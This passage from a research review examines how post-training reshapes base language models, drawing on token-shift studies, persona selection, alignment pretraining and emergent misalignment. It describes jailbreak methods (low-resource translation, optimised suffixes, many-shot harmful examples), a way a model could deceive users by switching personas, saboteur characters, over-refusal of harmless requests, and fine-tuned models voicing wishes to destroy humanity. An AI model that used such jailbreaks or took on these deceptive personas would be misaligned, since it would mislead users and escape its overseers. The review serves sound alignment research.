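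The base model in this test never has to continue from its own tokens, because at every position it reads what the aligned model has already written. If the disagreements were spread evenly, a base model choosing its own most likely tokens would depart from Llama 2 Chat's answer after three or four tokens on average. Since they are concentrated at the start, it would usually depart even sooner, and from then on the two texts could be completely different. The test therefore shows that the base model can continue an assistant's answer, but not that it can produce one on its own.

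Many tokens are also easy to predict. Any competent model can complete a half-written word or close a bracket, so a base model should often agree even with an assistant built from a different base. Running the test with another developer's base model would be a useful control. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 78% agreement comes from the shared origin and how much from the predictability of English.

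The two models also received slightly different inputs. Lin and colleagues explain in an appendix that they used the official chat templates for the aligned models and a simpler template with "Query" and "Answer" headings for the base models. The figures therefore reflect changes in both the weights and the formatting, as do the grammar comparisons in Section 2.

Even a small number of changes can be hard to work out. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a weak chess program that may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, though knowing which of its moves to change, and what to play instead, could be very complicated.

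### Reasoning models

In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team ran a similar comparison on models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They mainly studied two versions of Qwen2.5-32B. One was trained with DAPO, a method that has no KL penalty and allows relatively large changes, and the other with a more restrictive recipe called SimpleRL. Instead of ranks, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions P and Q with their average M:

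JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

It is zero when P and Q are identical and can't exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats.

The trained models wrote answers to problems from AIME 2024, a hard maths competition for school students. The divergence from the base model was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. It was again highest at the start of the answers, with a smaller rise at the end. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model produced many more large shifts. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports a similar contrast for Qwen3-14B, where reinforcement learning mostly shifted logical words such as "But" and "So".

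Where the distributions clearly differed, reinforcement learning had mostly reordered the base model's most likely tokens. The trained model's top token was already among the base model's top three in over 80% of these cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL.

The Qwen team tested whether these few shifts matter by letting one model write and having the other choose the token wherever their predictions differed by more than a set amount. The table gives results for AIME 2024, counting only swaps that changed the token.

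| Main writer | Model choosing the swapped tokens | Tokens swapped per answer | Accuracy without → with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% → over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% → over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% → under 8.5% |

The rows where the base model improves are more convincing, because almost any disturbance might ruin a long calculation, but few would raise accuracy from 8% to 44%. The base model can evidently write most of a correct solution if something steers it at the right moments.

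The trained model supplied under 8% of the tokens, but the procedure used it at every position to decide whether to make a swap. With DAPO, there were 280 swaps per answer of roughly 3,600 tokens. If the swaps followed no pattern, listing their positions would take about 1,400 bits per answer. Reinforcement learning must have taught the model some general way of finding these positions, and the share of changed tokens doesn't measure how complicated that method is.

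### Prompts in place of training

If a few words from an aligned model are enough to steer a base model toward aligned answers, a good prompt might do the same. Section 6 treated prompts as short programs; here the question is how good the answers are. Lin and colleagues wrote a 1,011-token prompt called URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context ALignment), which contains general instructions and three example exchanges. The example answers are friendly and well organised, and one is a refusal to help torture a friend who stole some money.

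GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded safety on a separate set of harmful requests. These are the averages over all six grades:

| Model | Base, simple template | Base with URIAL | Developer's aligned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

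Llama 2 7B's safety grade rose from 1.57 to 4.29 with three examples in the prompt and to 4.97 with eight, close to the Chat version's 5.00. In Lin and colleagues' comparison of 100 answers, people preferred prompted Mistral in 20.0% of cases and Mistral Instruct in 8.9%, and judged the rest ties.

These averages weight engagement as heavily as accuracy, which favours a prompt full of engaging examples. But prompted Mistral also scored higher on accuracy (4.50 against 4.29). In one case, Mistral Instruct wrongly denied that Facebook's parent company had changed its name, while the prompted base model answered that it had become Meta. The base model evidently contained the fact, and post-training made the model less likely to state it. A single early token ("No" instead of "Yes") can therefore change an answer's content as well as its style.

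Later tests were less favourable. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested URIAL on MT-Bench, a conversation test that had supplied only 8% of Lin and colleagues' questions. The prompted base models did fairly well on the first question of each conversation, but all except Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1 still scored below their developers' tuned versions. Those two models were both in the original study, so its choice of models made prompting look more generally effective than it is.

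On the second question, the prompted models did significantly worse than the tuned ones. The suggested reason is that the prompt contains no example of a longer conversation. That would fit the result in *LIMA* that adding 30 conversations to the training data greatly improved the model's replies in conversation.

Lin and colleagues accept that coding, maths and agentic work may still need training. The tuned models in their comparison date from 2023, when open models received far less post-training than they do now. Prompting can apparently recover most of what that lighter post-training added to a single reply, but it is much less clear that it could replace the training of a current reasoning model.

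### Instruction following without instructions

Hewitt and colleagues removed parts of instruction tuning to see which ones a base model needs. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B on the answers in LIMA's dataset, without the requests. A language model then compared their responses with those of the same base models tuned on both requests and answers. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. The models tuned only on answers won about 43% of the time, while the untuned base models won 2.4% and 4.7% of the time.

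Training on answers without their requests can't directly teach a model which answer belongs to which request, so the model must already have had most of that ability. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by checking whether a model gave the right answer a higher probability than the answer to another request. The base version of Llama 2 7B did so 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after instruction tuning. The base model can match answers to requests, but it gives other kinds of text an even higher probability.

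Even narrow training data was often enough. Llama 2 7B won 23.7% of comparisons after training only on school maths problems and 22.9% after training only on poems. When asked how the US states got their names, the poetry-trained model explained in prose. After training on chess games, the model won only 2.1% of comparisons because it answered almost everything with chess moves.

Finally, they left the weights alone and adjusted Llama 2's token probabilities with three handwritten rules:

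- The probability of ending the answer rises as the answer gets longer.
- The probabilities of 15 particular words and symbols change by fixed amounts.
- Tokens already used in the answer become less likely.

With these rules, the base model won 24.4% of comparisons. Removing any one rule lowered this to between 10.4% and 16.3%. Although 24.4% is far below 50% and many of the answers were only reasonable, it is striking that such crude rules produce a recognisable assistant.

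The second rule also shows why following instructions is different from being safe. It makes "I", "We" and "should" less likely, because the base model often began refusals of harmless requests with these words. The rules therefore improve the win rate partly by reducing refusals, and the win rate doesn't measure how the model responds to requests it ought to refuse.

### The price of making a rare answer normal

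These rules work by multiplication. Each token's new probability is proportional to its base probability times the exponential of a score. The ideal solution of RLHF from Section 1, π* = π_ref × exp(r/β) / Z, has the same form, but for whole answers. To see why it is ideal, start from what training with reward r and penalty strength β tries to maximise:

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where E is the average over the answers of the model π. Rearranging the solution gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z, and putting this into the objective turns it into

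β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best possible model.

With the settings of Section 1's example (a reward advantage of 1 and β = 0.1), training multiplies the odds of a good answer by about 22,000. If a request has two possible answers and the reference model gives the good one 1% of the time, its odds go from 1:99 to about 222:1, and it now appears about 99.6% of the time. The KL divergence from the reference model is

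0.9955 × ln(0.9955/0.01) + 0.0045 × ln(0.0045/0.99) ≈ 4.6 nats,

or about 6.6 bits.

Making a behaviour nearly certain requires a change of about log₂(1/p) bits, where p is its original probability, so the change needed grows slowly as the behaviour gets rarer. A behaviour that appears once in a million answers takes about 20 bits. But with these settings the reward is too small to produce that change, and any behaviour that starts out rarer than about one in 22,000 ends up in less than half of the answers. A behaviour with probability zero would stay at zero, since multiplying can't change it. In practice, the limits are extreme rarity and the fact that training seldom produces an example to reward.

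This calculation may also explain why token shifts are concentrated at the start. The KL divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the average divergences at each position. Suppose the base model begins with "Sorry" 1% of the time, always refuses when it does, and never refuses otherwise. If the reward depends only on refusing, the ideal trained model begins with "Sorry" 99.6% of the time and otherwise makes the same predictions as before. All 4.6 nats of divergence come from the first token. In a 200-token refusal, the base model's predictions could match the other 199 tokens, so counting matches would give 99.5% agreement even though the refusal rate had risen from 1% to 99.6%.

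Real answers are less tidy than this example, and aligned models also shift some later tokens. But the example shows that the rate of agreement can be high even when behaviour changes completely. We should even expect this if training selects among answers the base model can already give.

A developer can also select answers without any training. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and a reward model picks the best. If no two answers have the same reward, the resulting KL divergence is

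log n − (n − 1)/n,

and if ties are possible this is an upper bound. The formula follows from ranking all of the model's answers from worst (0) to best (1). The best of n random draws has density n·u^(n−1) at rank u, compared with a density of 1 for a single draw, and averaging the logarithm of that ratio gives the result.

For n = 100, the bound is 3.6 nats. Raising an answer's probability from 1% to 99.6% would take about 540 samples, for which the bound is 5.3 nats. The actual divergence is still 4.6 nats, because the final mix of the two answers is the same as in the earlier example. Large changes in behaviour can therefore produce a divergence of only a few nats, whether a developer gets them by training or by filtering, but filtering requires generating hundreds of answers for every request.

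### What fine-tuning adds inside the network

Comparing outputs can miss changes that occur inside the network and don't affect the next token. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, measure these for individual prompts. Each layer of a language model adds something to the hidden state it receives. At layer l, they feed the tuned model's hidden state x_l to both the tuned layer and the corresponding base layer. What the base layer adds is the pre-training component (PTC), and the difference between the two layers is the fine-tuning component (FTC):

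PTC_l = f_base(x_l), FTC_l = f_tuned(x_l) − f_base(x_l).

They add up each component over all layers at the last token of the prompt and compare the lengths of the two sums:

TuCo = ‖ΣFTC‖ / (‖ΣPTC‖ + ‖ΣFTC‖).

The tuning contribution is zero when fine-tuning adds nothing and approaches one when fine-tuning dominates. As expected, it was much lower for ordinary web text than for chat-style requests. The effect of fine-tuning on a model's processing therefore varies with the kind of prompt, and an average over one kind may poorly predict the effect on another.

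The fine-tuning component also affects behaviour. Making it 25% larger in Llama 2 13B raised the model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%, and adjusting its size improved scores on some exam subjects by up to 5%.

The results on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, are more relevant to alignment. Nuti and colleagues tested three kinds on seven open models: translating a harmful request into a language with little training data, adding a string of text found by an optimisation algorithm, and filling the prompt with examples of harmful answers. All three lowered the tuning contribution, which was also lower in successful attacks than in failed ones. In a 13-billion-weight Llama model, a randomly chosen successful attack would have a lower tuning contribution than a randomly chosen failed one about 87% of the time.

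One interpretation is that jailbreaks work by weakening the effect of fine-tuning. But the attacks also make a prompt look less like the conversations used in fine-tuning, which could lower the measure by itself. The difference between successful and failed attacks is better evidence, but it is still a correlation. More unusual prompts might both lower the measure and be more likely to succeed.

The measure also shares a limitation with the token test. The base layers always receive hidden states produced by the tuned model, so the pre-training component includes the base layers' responses to changes that fine-tuning made earlier in the network. A small early change that redirects everything after it can therefore have a low tuning contribution, just as a single "Sorry" hardly affects the count of shifted tokens.

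## Why would a small change be enough?

The measurements so far show how small the change is, but not why it is enough. Researchers have offered three main explanations. Alignment training may select one of many characters that a pre-trained model can already imitate. Reinforcement learning may find the solution closest to the starting model. And a pass-or-fail reward may carry so little information that learning from it doesn't require a large change. The main experiments on character selection directly test values and safety, while those on the other two ideas mostly use maths, science questions and similar tasks.

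### Choosing a character

A base model learns from text by nurses, novelists, trolls and fraudsters. Working out what kind of person is writing helps it predict what comes next, so it learns to imitate many kinds of writer. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, that post-training draws out and refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. They named the idea and collected the evidence for it, but don't claim to have invented it.

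A strong version of this account treats fine-tuning as a Bayesian update. The base model gives each character a prior probability, and each training example favours the characters most likely to have written it:

P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(examples | character).

Suppose there are only three characters, and a developer fine-tunes the model on five good answers.

| Character | Before training | Chance of writing a good answer | After five good answers |
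|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful expert | 1% | 50% | 90.8% |
| Careless forum poster | 98.9% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Saboteur posing as an expert | 0.1% | 50% | 9.1% |

Each good answer multiplies the odds that the writer is an expert rather than a forum poster by ten. Five good answers multiply them by 100,000, which is enough to favor the expert even if forum posters greatly outnumber experts. Bayes' rule doesn't determine how much the weights must change, but if the model can already write like an expert, training only has to make it do so more often.

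The saboteur's share also rises about ninetyfold, because the examples fit the saboteur as well as they fit the expert. More examples of the same kind would never reduce that share much below 9.1%. This is the worry about deceptive writers from Section 1. In this model, the saboteur's final share depends on how common saboteurs were relative to experts before fine-tuning.

If post-training selects a character, the model should already have internal representations of character before post-training. Marks and colleagues cite several studies that found this. Wang and colleagues (2025) studied versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training (Section 9). They found an internal feature that strengthens or weakens the bad behaviour and also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) found directions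 in the hidden states for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy, and both prompts and training can move a model along them. Lu and colleagues identified an "Assistant Axis" that runs from helpful, professional characters to very different ones. It also exists in the base versions of the models, where it seems to represent human characters who resemble the Assistant.

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that features carried over from pre-training may be easier to interpret, which would bias the evidence in favour of their account. Some features appear only after post-training, though Minder and others (2025) found that these made up less than 1% of the total in their setting. Such features often relate to refusals, among other things, so even a small share could matter a lot for safety.

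### Is the character the whole story?

One of Anthropic's experiments is hard to explain as pure selection. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss decides between two tasks, a probability problem and a plan to poison a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result. Claude continued it with the harmless outcome 88% of the time and the harmful one 1% of the time, while its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Because the text belonged to the user, learning only how the Assistant speaks would not explain Claude's bias toward the harmless outcome. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may influence everything the model writes, or that the model itself may have acquired similar preferences.

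They also describe how a model could deceive users even if none of its characters were deceptive. Suppose a model can imitate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A developer trains it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to imitate a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be telling the truth when he said he knew nothing about them, but the system would still be deceiving users, because it could have answered as Alice.

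A more general objection is that the account is hard to refute. Marks and colleagues attribute strange arithmetic mistakes, self-contradictions and the success of gibberish jailbreaks to the model's imperfect imitation of the Assistant. They may be right, but if poor imitation can explain any behaviour that doesn't fit the character, watching a finished assistant is a weak test of the account. They say they are unsure how complete the account is.

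### Changing the pre-training text

A better test is to change the pre-training text and keep post-training the same. In the three-character example, the result of fine-tuning depends on the prior probabilities, so assistants built from models pre-trained on different text should behave differently.

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) took an early step towards this test with models of 124 million weights. In its most successful method, an automatic scorer labelled each sentence of the training text good or bad, and the model learned to predict the text along with its labels. When the researchers started the model with the "good" label, the text it generated had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pre-training. The model had learned to write both kinds of text, and the label selected one of them.

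They also tested adding the labels later in training. On a measure of leaked personal information, where lower is better, models scored 0.0013 with labels throughout training, 0.0018 with labels only in the second half, and 0.0023 with labels only in the last tenth. (The paper's text gives the last run 3.3 billion tokens, apparently a misprint for 330 million.) The models that got labels earlier also saw more of them, so these scores don't show how much of the difference is due to timing and how much to quantity. Korbak and colleagues didn't put the models through alignment training afterwards, so the experiment also doesn't show whether the effects of pre-training would survive it.

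Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models of 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of invented situations, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. This table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned option.

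| Pre-training text | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The synthetic documents described situations like those in the article questions, which could have made that part of the test too easy. But the researchers wrote no documents for the textbook questions, and the improvement there was almost as large.

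All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. This is good evidence that the result of alignment training depends on the text the model was trained on earlier. However, the post-training data mostly covered misuse and toxic language, and data about deception or power-seeking might have narrowed the gap.

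After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs chose the misaligned option less often than the model trained on ordinary text, the opposite of what a simple Bayesian account predicts. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to target. When they added such documents only late in training, the harm persisted after post-training.

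The test is also simple, so a model could learn that the cautious option is usually the right answer to questions about AI without becoming more cautious when it acts. Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition, and their post-training included no reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

### Does the timing matter?

In Tice and colleagues' experiment, well-behaved examples worked almost as well when they appeared only in the final 1% of pre-training as when they were spread throughout it. The misalignment rates after post-training were 15.2% and 13.2%, respectively. The content of the text may therefore matter more than when it appears in training, as with the facts in Section 2.

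*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) found a much bigger advantage for starting early. A language model added short first-person comments to about 10% of the training documents, judging the content by a written constitution (a list of values). One model with 3 billion weights was trained on these comments throughout its 500 billion tokens of training, while another was trained on the same comments only at the end. Both then received the same SFT.

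In moral dilemmas unlike those in the training data, the early model chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the late one. In a smaller version of the experiment, with 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, the gap was only about 4 points. But the late model resisted jailbreaks as well as the early one or slightly better, so the best timing may depend on whether the aim is to change a model's values or to make it refuse. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) complicates the question of timing further, because its safest base models first received safety data 20% or 60% of the way through pre-training.

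When the SFT answers expressed the same character as the comments, the early model had an advantage on the dilemmas, but this mostly disappeared with ordinary answers to the same prompts. This supports the selection account, since fine-tuning should favour a character only if the examples resemble what that character would write. In another test, Minder and colleagues removed every SFT example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The early model still cited that article at 21% of its usual rate, while a model trained without the comments never cited it.

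They conclude that post-training "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining". That claim is too strong for their experiments, which used only SFT, on 300,000 conversations, and no reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Teaching Claude Why* (2026), an outside summary of Anthropic's work, reports that among small Claude models with different starting data, those that began better aligned kept their lead through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

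Training on documents between pre-training and alignment fine-tuning can also change the effect of the fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic discussions of a document describing the values a developer wants. Two models given identical alignment fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which document the discussions were about. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) reports that training on documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, improved behaviour on tests very different from the training material.

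Some results show a weaker influence from pre-training. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal* (2026) varied the share of misaligned pre-training data in an artificial world and found little effect on how far misbehaviour later spread from one narrow task to others. Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs also failed to prevent this kind of spread. The pre-training text seems to influence which character a model starts with more than how easily later training can replace that character.

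### The nearest solution that works

A model can usually earn the same reward in many ways. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that reinforcement learning tends to find the way that changes the model's outputs least. Their argument builds on the contrast described in Section 3 between reinforcement learning, which reweights the model's own answers, and SFT, which imitates outside text.

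Let p be the probability that the starting model π₀ answers a question correctly, and let q be any distribution over correct answers only. Then

KL(q‖π₀) = log(1/p) + KL(q‖π₀ restricted to correct answers).

The first term is the minimum change needed to never be wrong. The second is zero only when q keeps the correct answers in their original proportions, as happens when you sample from the model and throw away the mistakes.

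For example, suppose a model solves a problem by method A 8% of the time, by method B 2% of the time, and fails the other 90% of the time. Keeping only its successes gives 80% A and 20% B, which has a divergence of log 10, or 2.3 nats, from the original model. SFT on a textbook that always uses method B could make the model equally accurate, but the divergence would be log 50, or 3.9 nats.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the closest model that always passes. This doesn't require the explicit penalty in the KL-regularised solution of Section 7. But the proof assumes that any mixture of two achievable models is also achievable. This isn't generally true of neural networks, so support for the claim in real models has to come from experiments.

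They trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct separately on maths, science questions and software tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task they compared SFT with GRPO (the reinforcement learning method from Section 4) at many settings, then tested the models on unrelated abilities. As reinforcement learning improved the new skill, the earlier abilities hardly changed. Models trained with SFT reached similar scores on the new task but lost much more of their earlier abilities, especially after maths training.

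The advantage seems to come from the answers used in training more than from reinforcement learning itself. In a toy task with handwritten digits, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which set of correct labels was closest to the starting model. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. KL divergence predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96 in this task, where 1 is a perfect fit, and 0.71 in language models.

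Measures of how far the weights had moved predicted forgetting much less well, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58 in the toy task. RL's Razor therefore explains small changes in outputs, but doesn't by itself explain small changes in weights. The three-gate theory in Section 3 is an attempt to connect the two. Shenfeld and colleagues also confirmed that the sparsity described in that section disappears with 32-bit training, while performance stays the same.

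### How much can a pass-or-fail reward teach?

An episode of reinforcement learning is one attempt at a task. If the reward is only pass or fail, each episode supplies at most one bit of information, so 100,000 episodes supply at most 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes. The total is lower when the results are predictable. A model that passes 1% of the time gets about 0.08 bits per episode on average, or about one kilobyte over 100,000 episodes.

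Two training runs with the same starting model, problems, settings and random seed can reach different weights only if at least one reward differs. Anyone who has everything else could therefore rebuild the trained model from a 12.5-kilobyte file of the rewards.

That much information would fit into 6,250 adjustable numbers of 16 bits each. *SFT v RL* (2025), a blog post, describes a similar calculation by John Schulman of Thinking Machines Lab. The rewards from about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each supply at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 LoRA for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million adjustable numbers. At 16 bits each, those numbers can hold 150 times as much information, which helps explain why such a small adapter can be enough for reinforcement learning.

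But having room for the information doesn't guarantee that training will succeed, because the adjustable numbers must also be able to produce the right change. How many adjustable numbers a model needs varies between model families (Section 4). The bound also doesn't limit how far the weights move, since a few rewards can move billions of weights a long way if training takes large steps. And some of the bits may be useless, as with the random rewards in Section 4.

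The one-bit limit doesn't apply to SFT, which trains the model to predict every token of the answer. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the information in supervised learning grows with the number of tokens, while in this kind of reinforcement learning it stays roughly constant per episode. By the estimate in Section 6, LIMA's training set contains about 2.25 million bits, over twenty times the limit for 100,000 pass-or-fail episodes. The limit also doesn't apply to RLHF when the reward model gives each answer a score with many possible values.

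For comparison, Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that pre-training uses about 3 bits of model capacity per token, assuming that GPT-4 has a trillion weights of about 30 bits each and learned from 10 trillion tokens. The model probably learned less than its weights can store. At the 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight reported in Section 2, the figure would be 0.2 bits per token. Even then, the model would learn more from a million tokens of pre-training than it could from 100,000 pass-or-fail episodes.

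Such calculations don't show that reinforcement learning can only bring out behaviours the base model already has, although *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that some people infer this. Marks and colleagues point out that networks with random starting weights have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without learning from human games. The rules and the result of each game were almost the only outside information, and it took a great deal of computation to turn them into skill. A small number of bits can therefore lead to new abilities, although it may take a very large number of attempts.

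### Which explanations are about alignment?

RL's Razor and the limit on information would apply equally to a harmful reward. If a developer rewarded a model for insulting its users, each pass-or-fail episode would still supply at most one bit of information, and training would still tend towards the nearest model that insults people. So the two explanations help explain why a short run of reinforcement learning can change a model so little, but they give no reason to think that good values are especially easy to reach.

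Character selection is more specific to alignment, because it predicts that the result will depend on how AI systems and other characters behave in the training text. The pre-training experiments support this prediction, with the exceptions above. But character selection can also explain how a few examples teach a model to talk like a pirate, and it does not imply that a helpful character is easier to select than a harmful one.

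The explanations also cover different parts of post-training. In OLMo 2 1B, nearly all the movement in post-training came from SFT (Section 3), so the two explanations based on reinforcement learning account for very little of it. The candidate explanations for the SFT update are character selection and two general reasons from earlier sections: post-training is short and uses small steps, and good pre-training lowers the number of adjustable values a new task needs.

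## Does a small change in the weights mean a small or lasting change in behaviour?

If a short update can turn a base model into an assistant, another might change how the assistant behaves. Researchers have tested this mostly by counting harmful or misaligned answers, so most of the results below concern values and safety directly. A few experiments use positive and negative film reviews as a stand-in.

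### Equal steps, unequal effects

A small step δ changes the model's outputs by a KL divergence of about ½ δᵀFδ (Section 3), where the Fisher matrix F gives the sensitivity in every direction. Two steps of equal length can therefore have very different effects. A step of length 0.1 in a direction with sensitivity 100 gives a divergence of ½ × 100 × 0.01, or 0.5 nats. A step of the same length in a direction with sensitivity 0.0001 gives 0.0000005 nats, a million times less. The second step would have to be a thousand times longer to have the same effect.

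Sensitive directions can be dangerous even though a random change to the weights is very unlikely to move far along them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, calculate that the share of a random step's squared length that lies within a small set of directions is, on average, the number of those directions divided by the number of weights. With 1,000 sensitive directions in a model of seven billion weights, that is one part in seven million. This is consistent with the broad basins of safe behaviour in Section 5, but the calculation doesn't carry over to training, because training steps aren't random.

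### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

The best-known case of a narrow change with broad effects is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 and described again in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no mention of the flaws. When asked open-ended questions unrelated to code, the models sometimes expressed views ranging from misogyny to a wish to destroy humanity.

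*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) summarises those results and extends them with new experiments on Qwen2.5. The table combines both sets of results.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Misaligned answers | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | about 20% | Betley and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | about 50% | Betley and colleagues |
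| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B Instruct | Insecure code, LoRA of rank 32 | 4.7% | Betley and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | Insecure code, LoRA of rank 32 | 3.4% | Drake and Eberstadt |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | Insecure code, all weights | 0.3% | Drake and Eberstadt |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | Bad medical advice, all weights | 22.1% | Drake and Eberstadt |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | Good medical advice, all weights | 1.0% | Drake and Eberstadt |

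Betley and colleagues report the share of coherent answers that are misaligned, while Drake and Eberstadt report the share of all answers. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the experiment on the Coder model, 6.6% of coherent answers and 4.8% of all answers were misaligned.

A very low-rank update can be enough to misalign a model. Drake and Eberstadt trained a model on insecure code and found misaligned answers 10.4% of the time with a rank-1 LoRA, 7.4% with rank 8, 5.1% with rank 32 and 1.3% with rank 64. A rank-1 LoRA for this model has roughly 8 million trainable parameters, about 0.03% of the number of weights in the model. Training all the weights shifted the model's hidden states 1.75 times as far as the rank-1 LoRA did. By both measures, the smaller change harmed the model's behaviour more.

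Part of the drop occurred because models trained at higher ranks answered more of the questions with code, which can't express a wish to destroy humanity. But the rate also fell among coherent answers in prose, from 15.8% at rank 1 to 3.1% at rank 64.

These results don't show that low rank causes the misbehaviour. The 7- and 14-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5 stayed at or below about 2% at every rank, and training all the weights on bad medical advice still produced plenty of misaligned answers. The individual figures are also uncertain, because rank 32 gave 5.1% in this series and 3.4% in the main comparison.

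Other open models vary a great deal in how misaligned they become after fine-tuning on insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compares the effects of fine-tuning on insecure and secure code in twelve of them, mostly with two runs each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned in both runs. Llama 3.3 70B didn't, but in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) its share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7% after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. Although the two studies use different training set-ups and measures, a gap this large suggests that the content of the training data matters at least as much as the choice of model.

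Training on narrow data barely changes the behaviour of some recent models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) ranks eight open-weight models by how far several kinds of narrow data shift their behaviour. Qwen3.8-27B was the most resistant, with an average shift of just 0.001 on a measure where the eight models' results cover almost the full range. Gemma 4 31B was the next most resistant. All eight models also became less coherent. When coherence drops a lot, the answers left to judge may be unrepresentative, so a high misalignment score can partly reflect a broken model.

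### Why does the misbehaviour spread?

One explanation is that fine-tuning erodes alignment and the model moves back towards its base version. Another is that fine-tuning amplifies a bad character the model could already imitate, which fits the persona selection account in Section 8. The model's behaviour can look the same under both explanations, but they predict different movements in its hidden states.

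Drake and Eberstadt tracked movement along two directions, from the base model to the instruct model and from aligned answers to misaligned ones. All the fine-tuned instruct models had moved back towards the base model with similar cosines (−0.75 to −0.80), including those trained on secure code, which behaved well. Only the LoRA models trained on insecure code had moved towards misaligned answers, with a cosine of 0.11 for the instruct model, compared with about zero after secure code. This erosion therefore doesn't produce broad misbehaviour by itself.

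The cosine of 0.11 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Drake and Eberstadt derived the misaligned direction partly from the same LoRA models. Their interventions are more convincing. Adding the direction to a model that shared only its pre-training with the source made 2.8% of its answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Removing the direction from a model trained on openly harmful data cut its rate of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%.

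That still leaves half of the misaligned answers unexplained. When Drake and Eberstadt tried to prevent misalignment by steering a model away from this direction while it trained on bad medical advice, the rate of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. A single bad character that training strengthens or weakens can't account for this increase.

They attribute the effect of rank to capacity. A LoRA with very low rank may have too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate habit, so training instead strengthens a character who would write such code, which needs less capacity. A LoRA with higher rank can learn the habit without the character. The evidence for this last claim is thin, since the share of answers containing insecure code rose unevenly with rank (1.4%, 3.2%, 1.4% and 5.4%).

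A better test is inoculation, which adds a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts. Writing insecure code then no longer implies a bad character, because the user asked for it. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiment, inoculation cut misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero.

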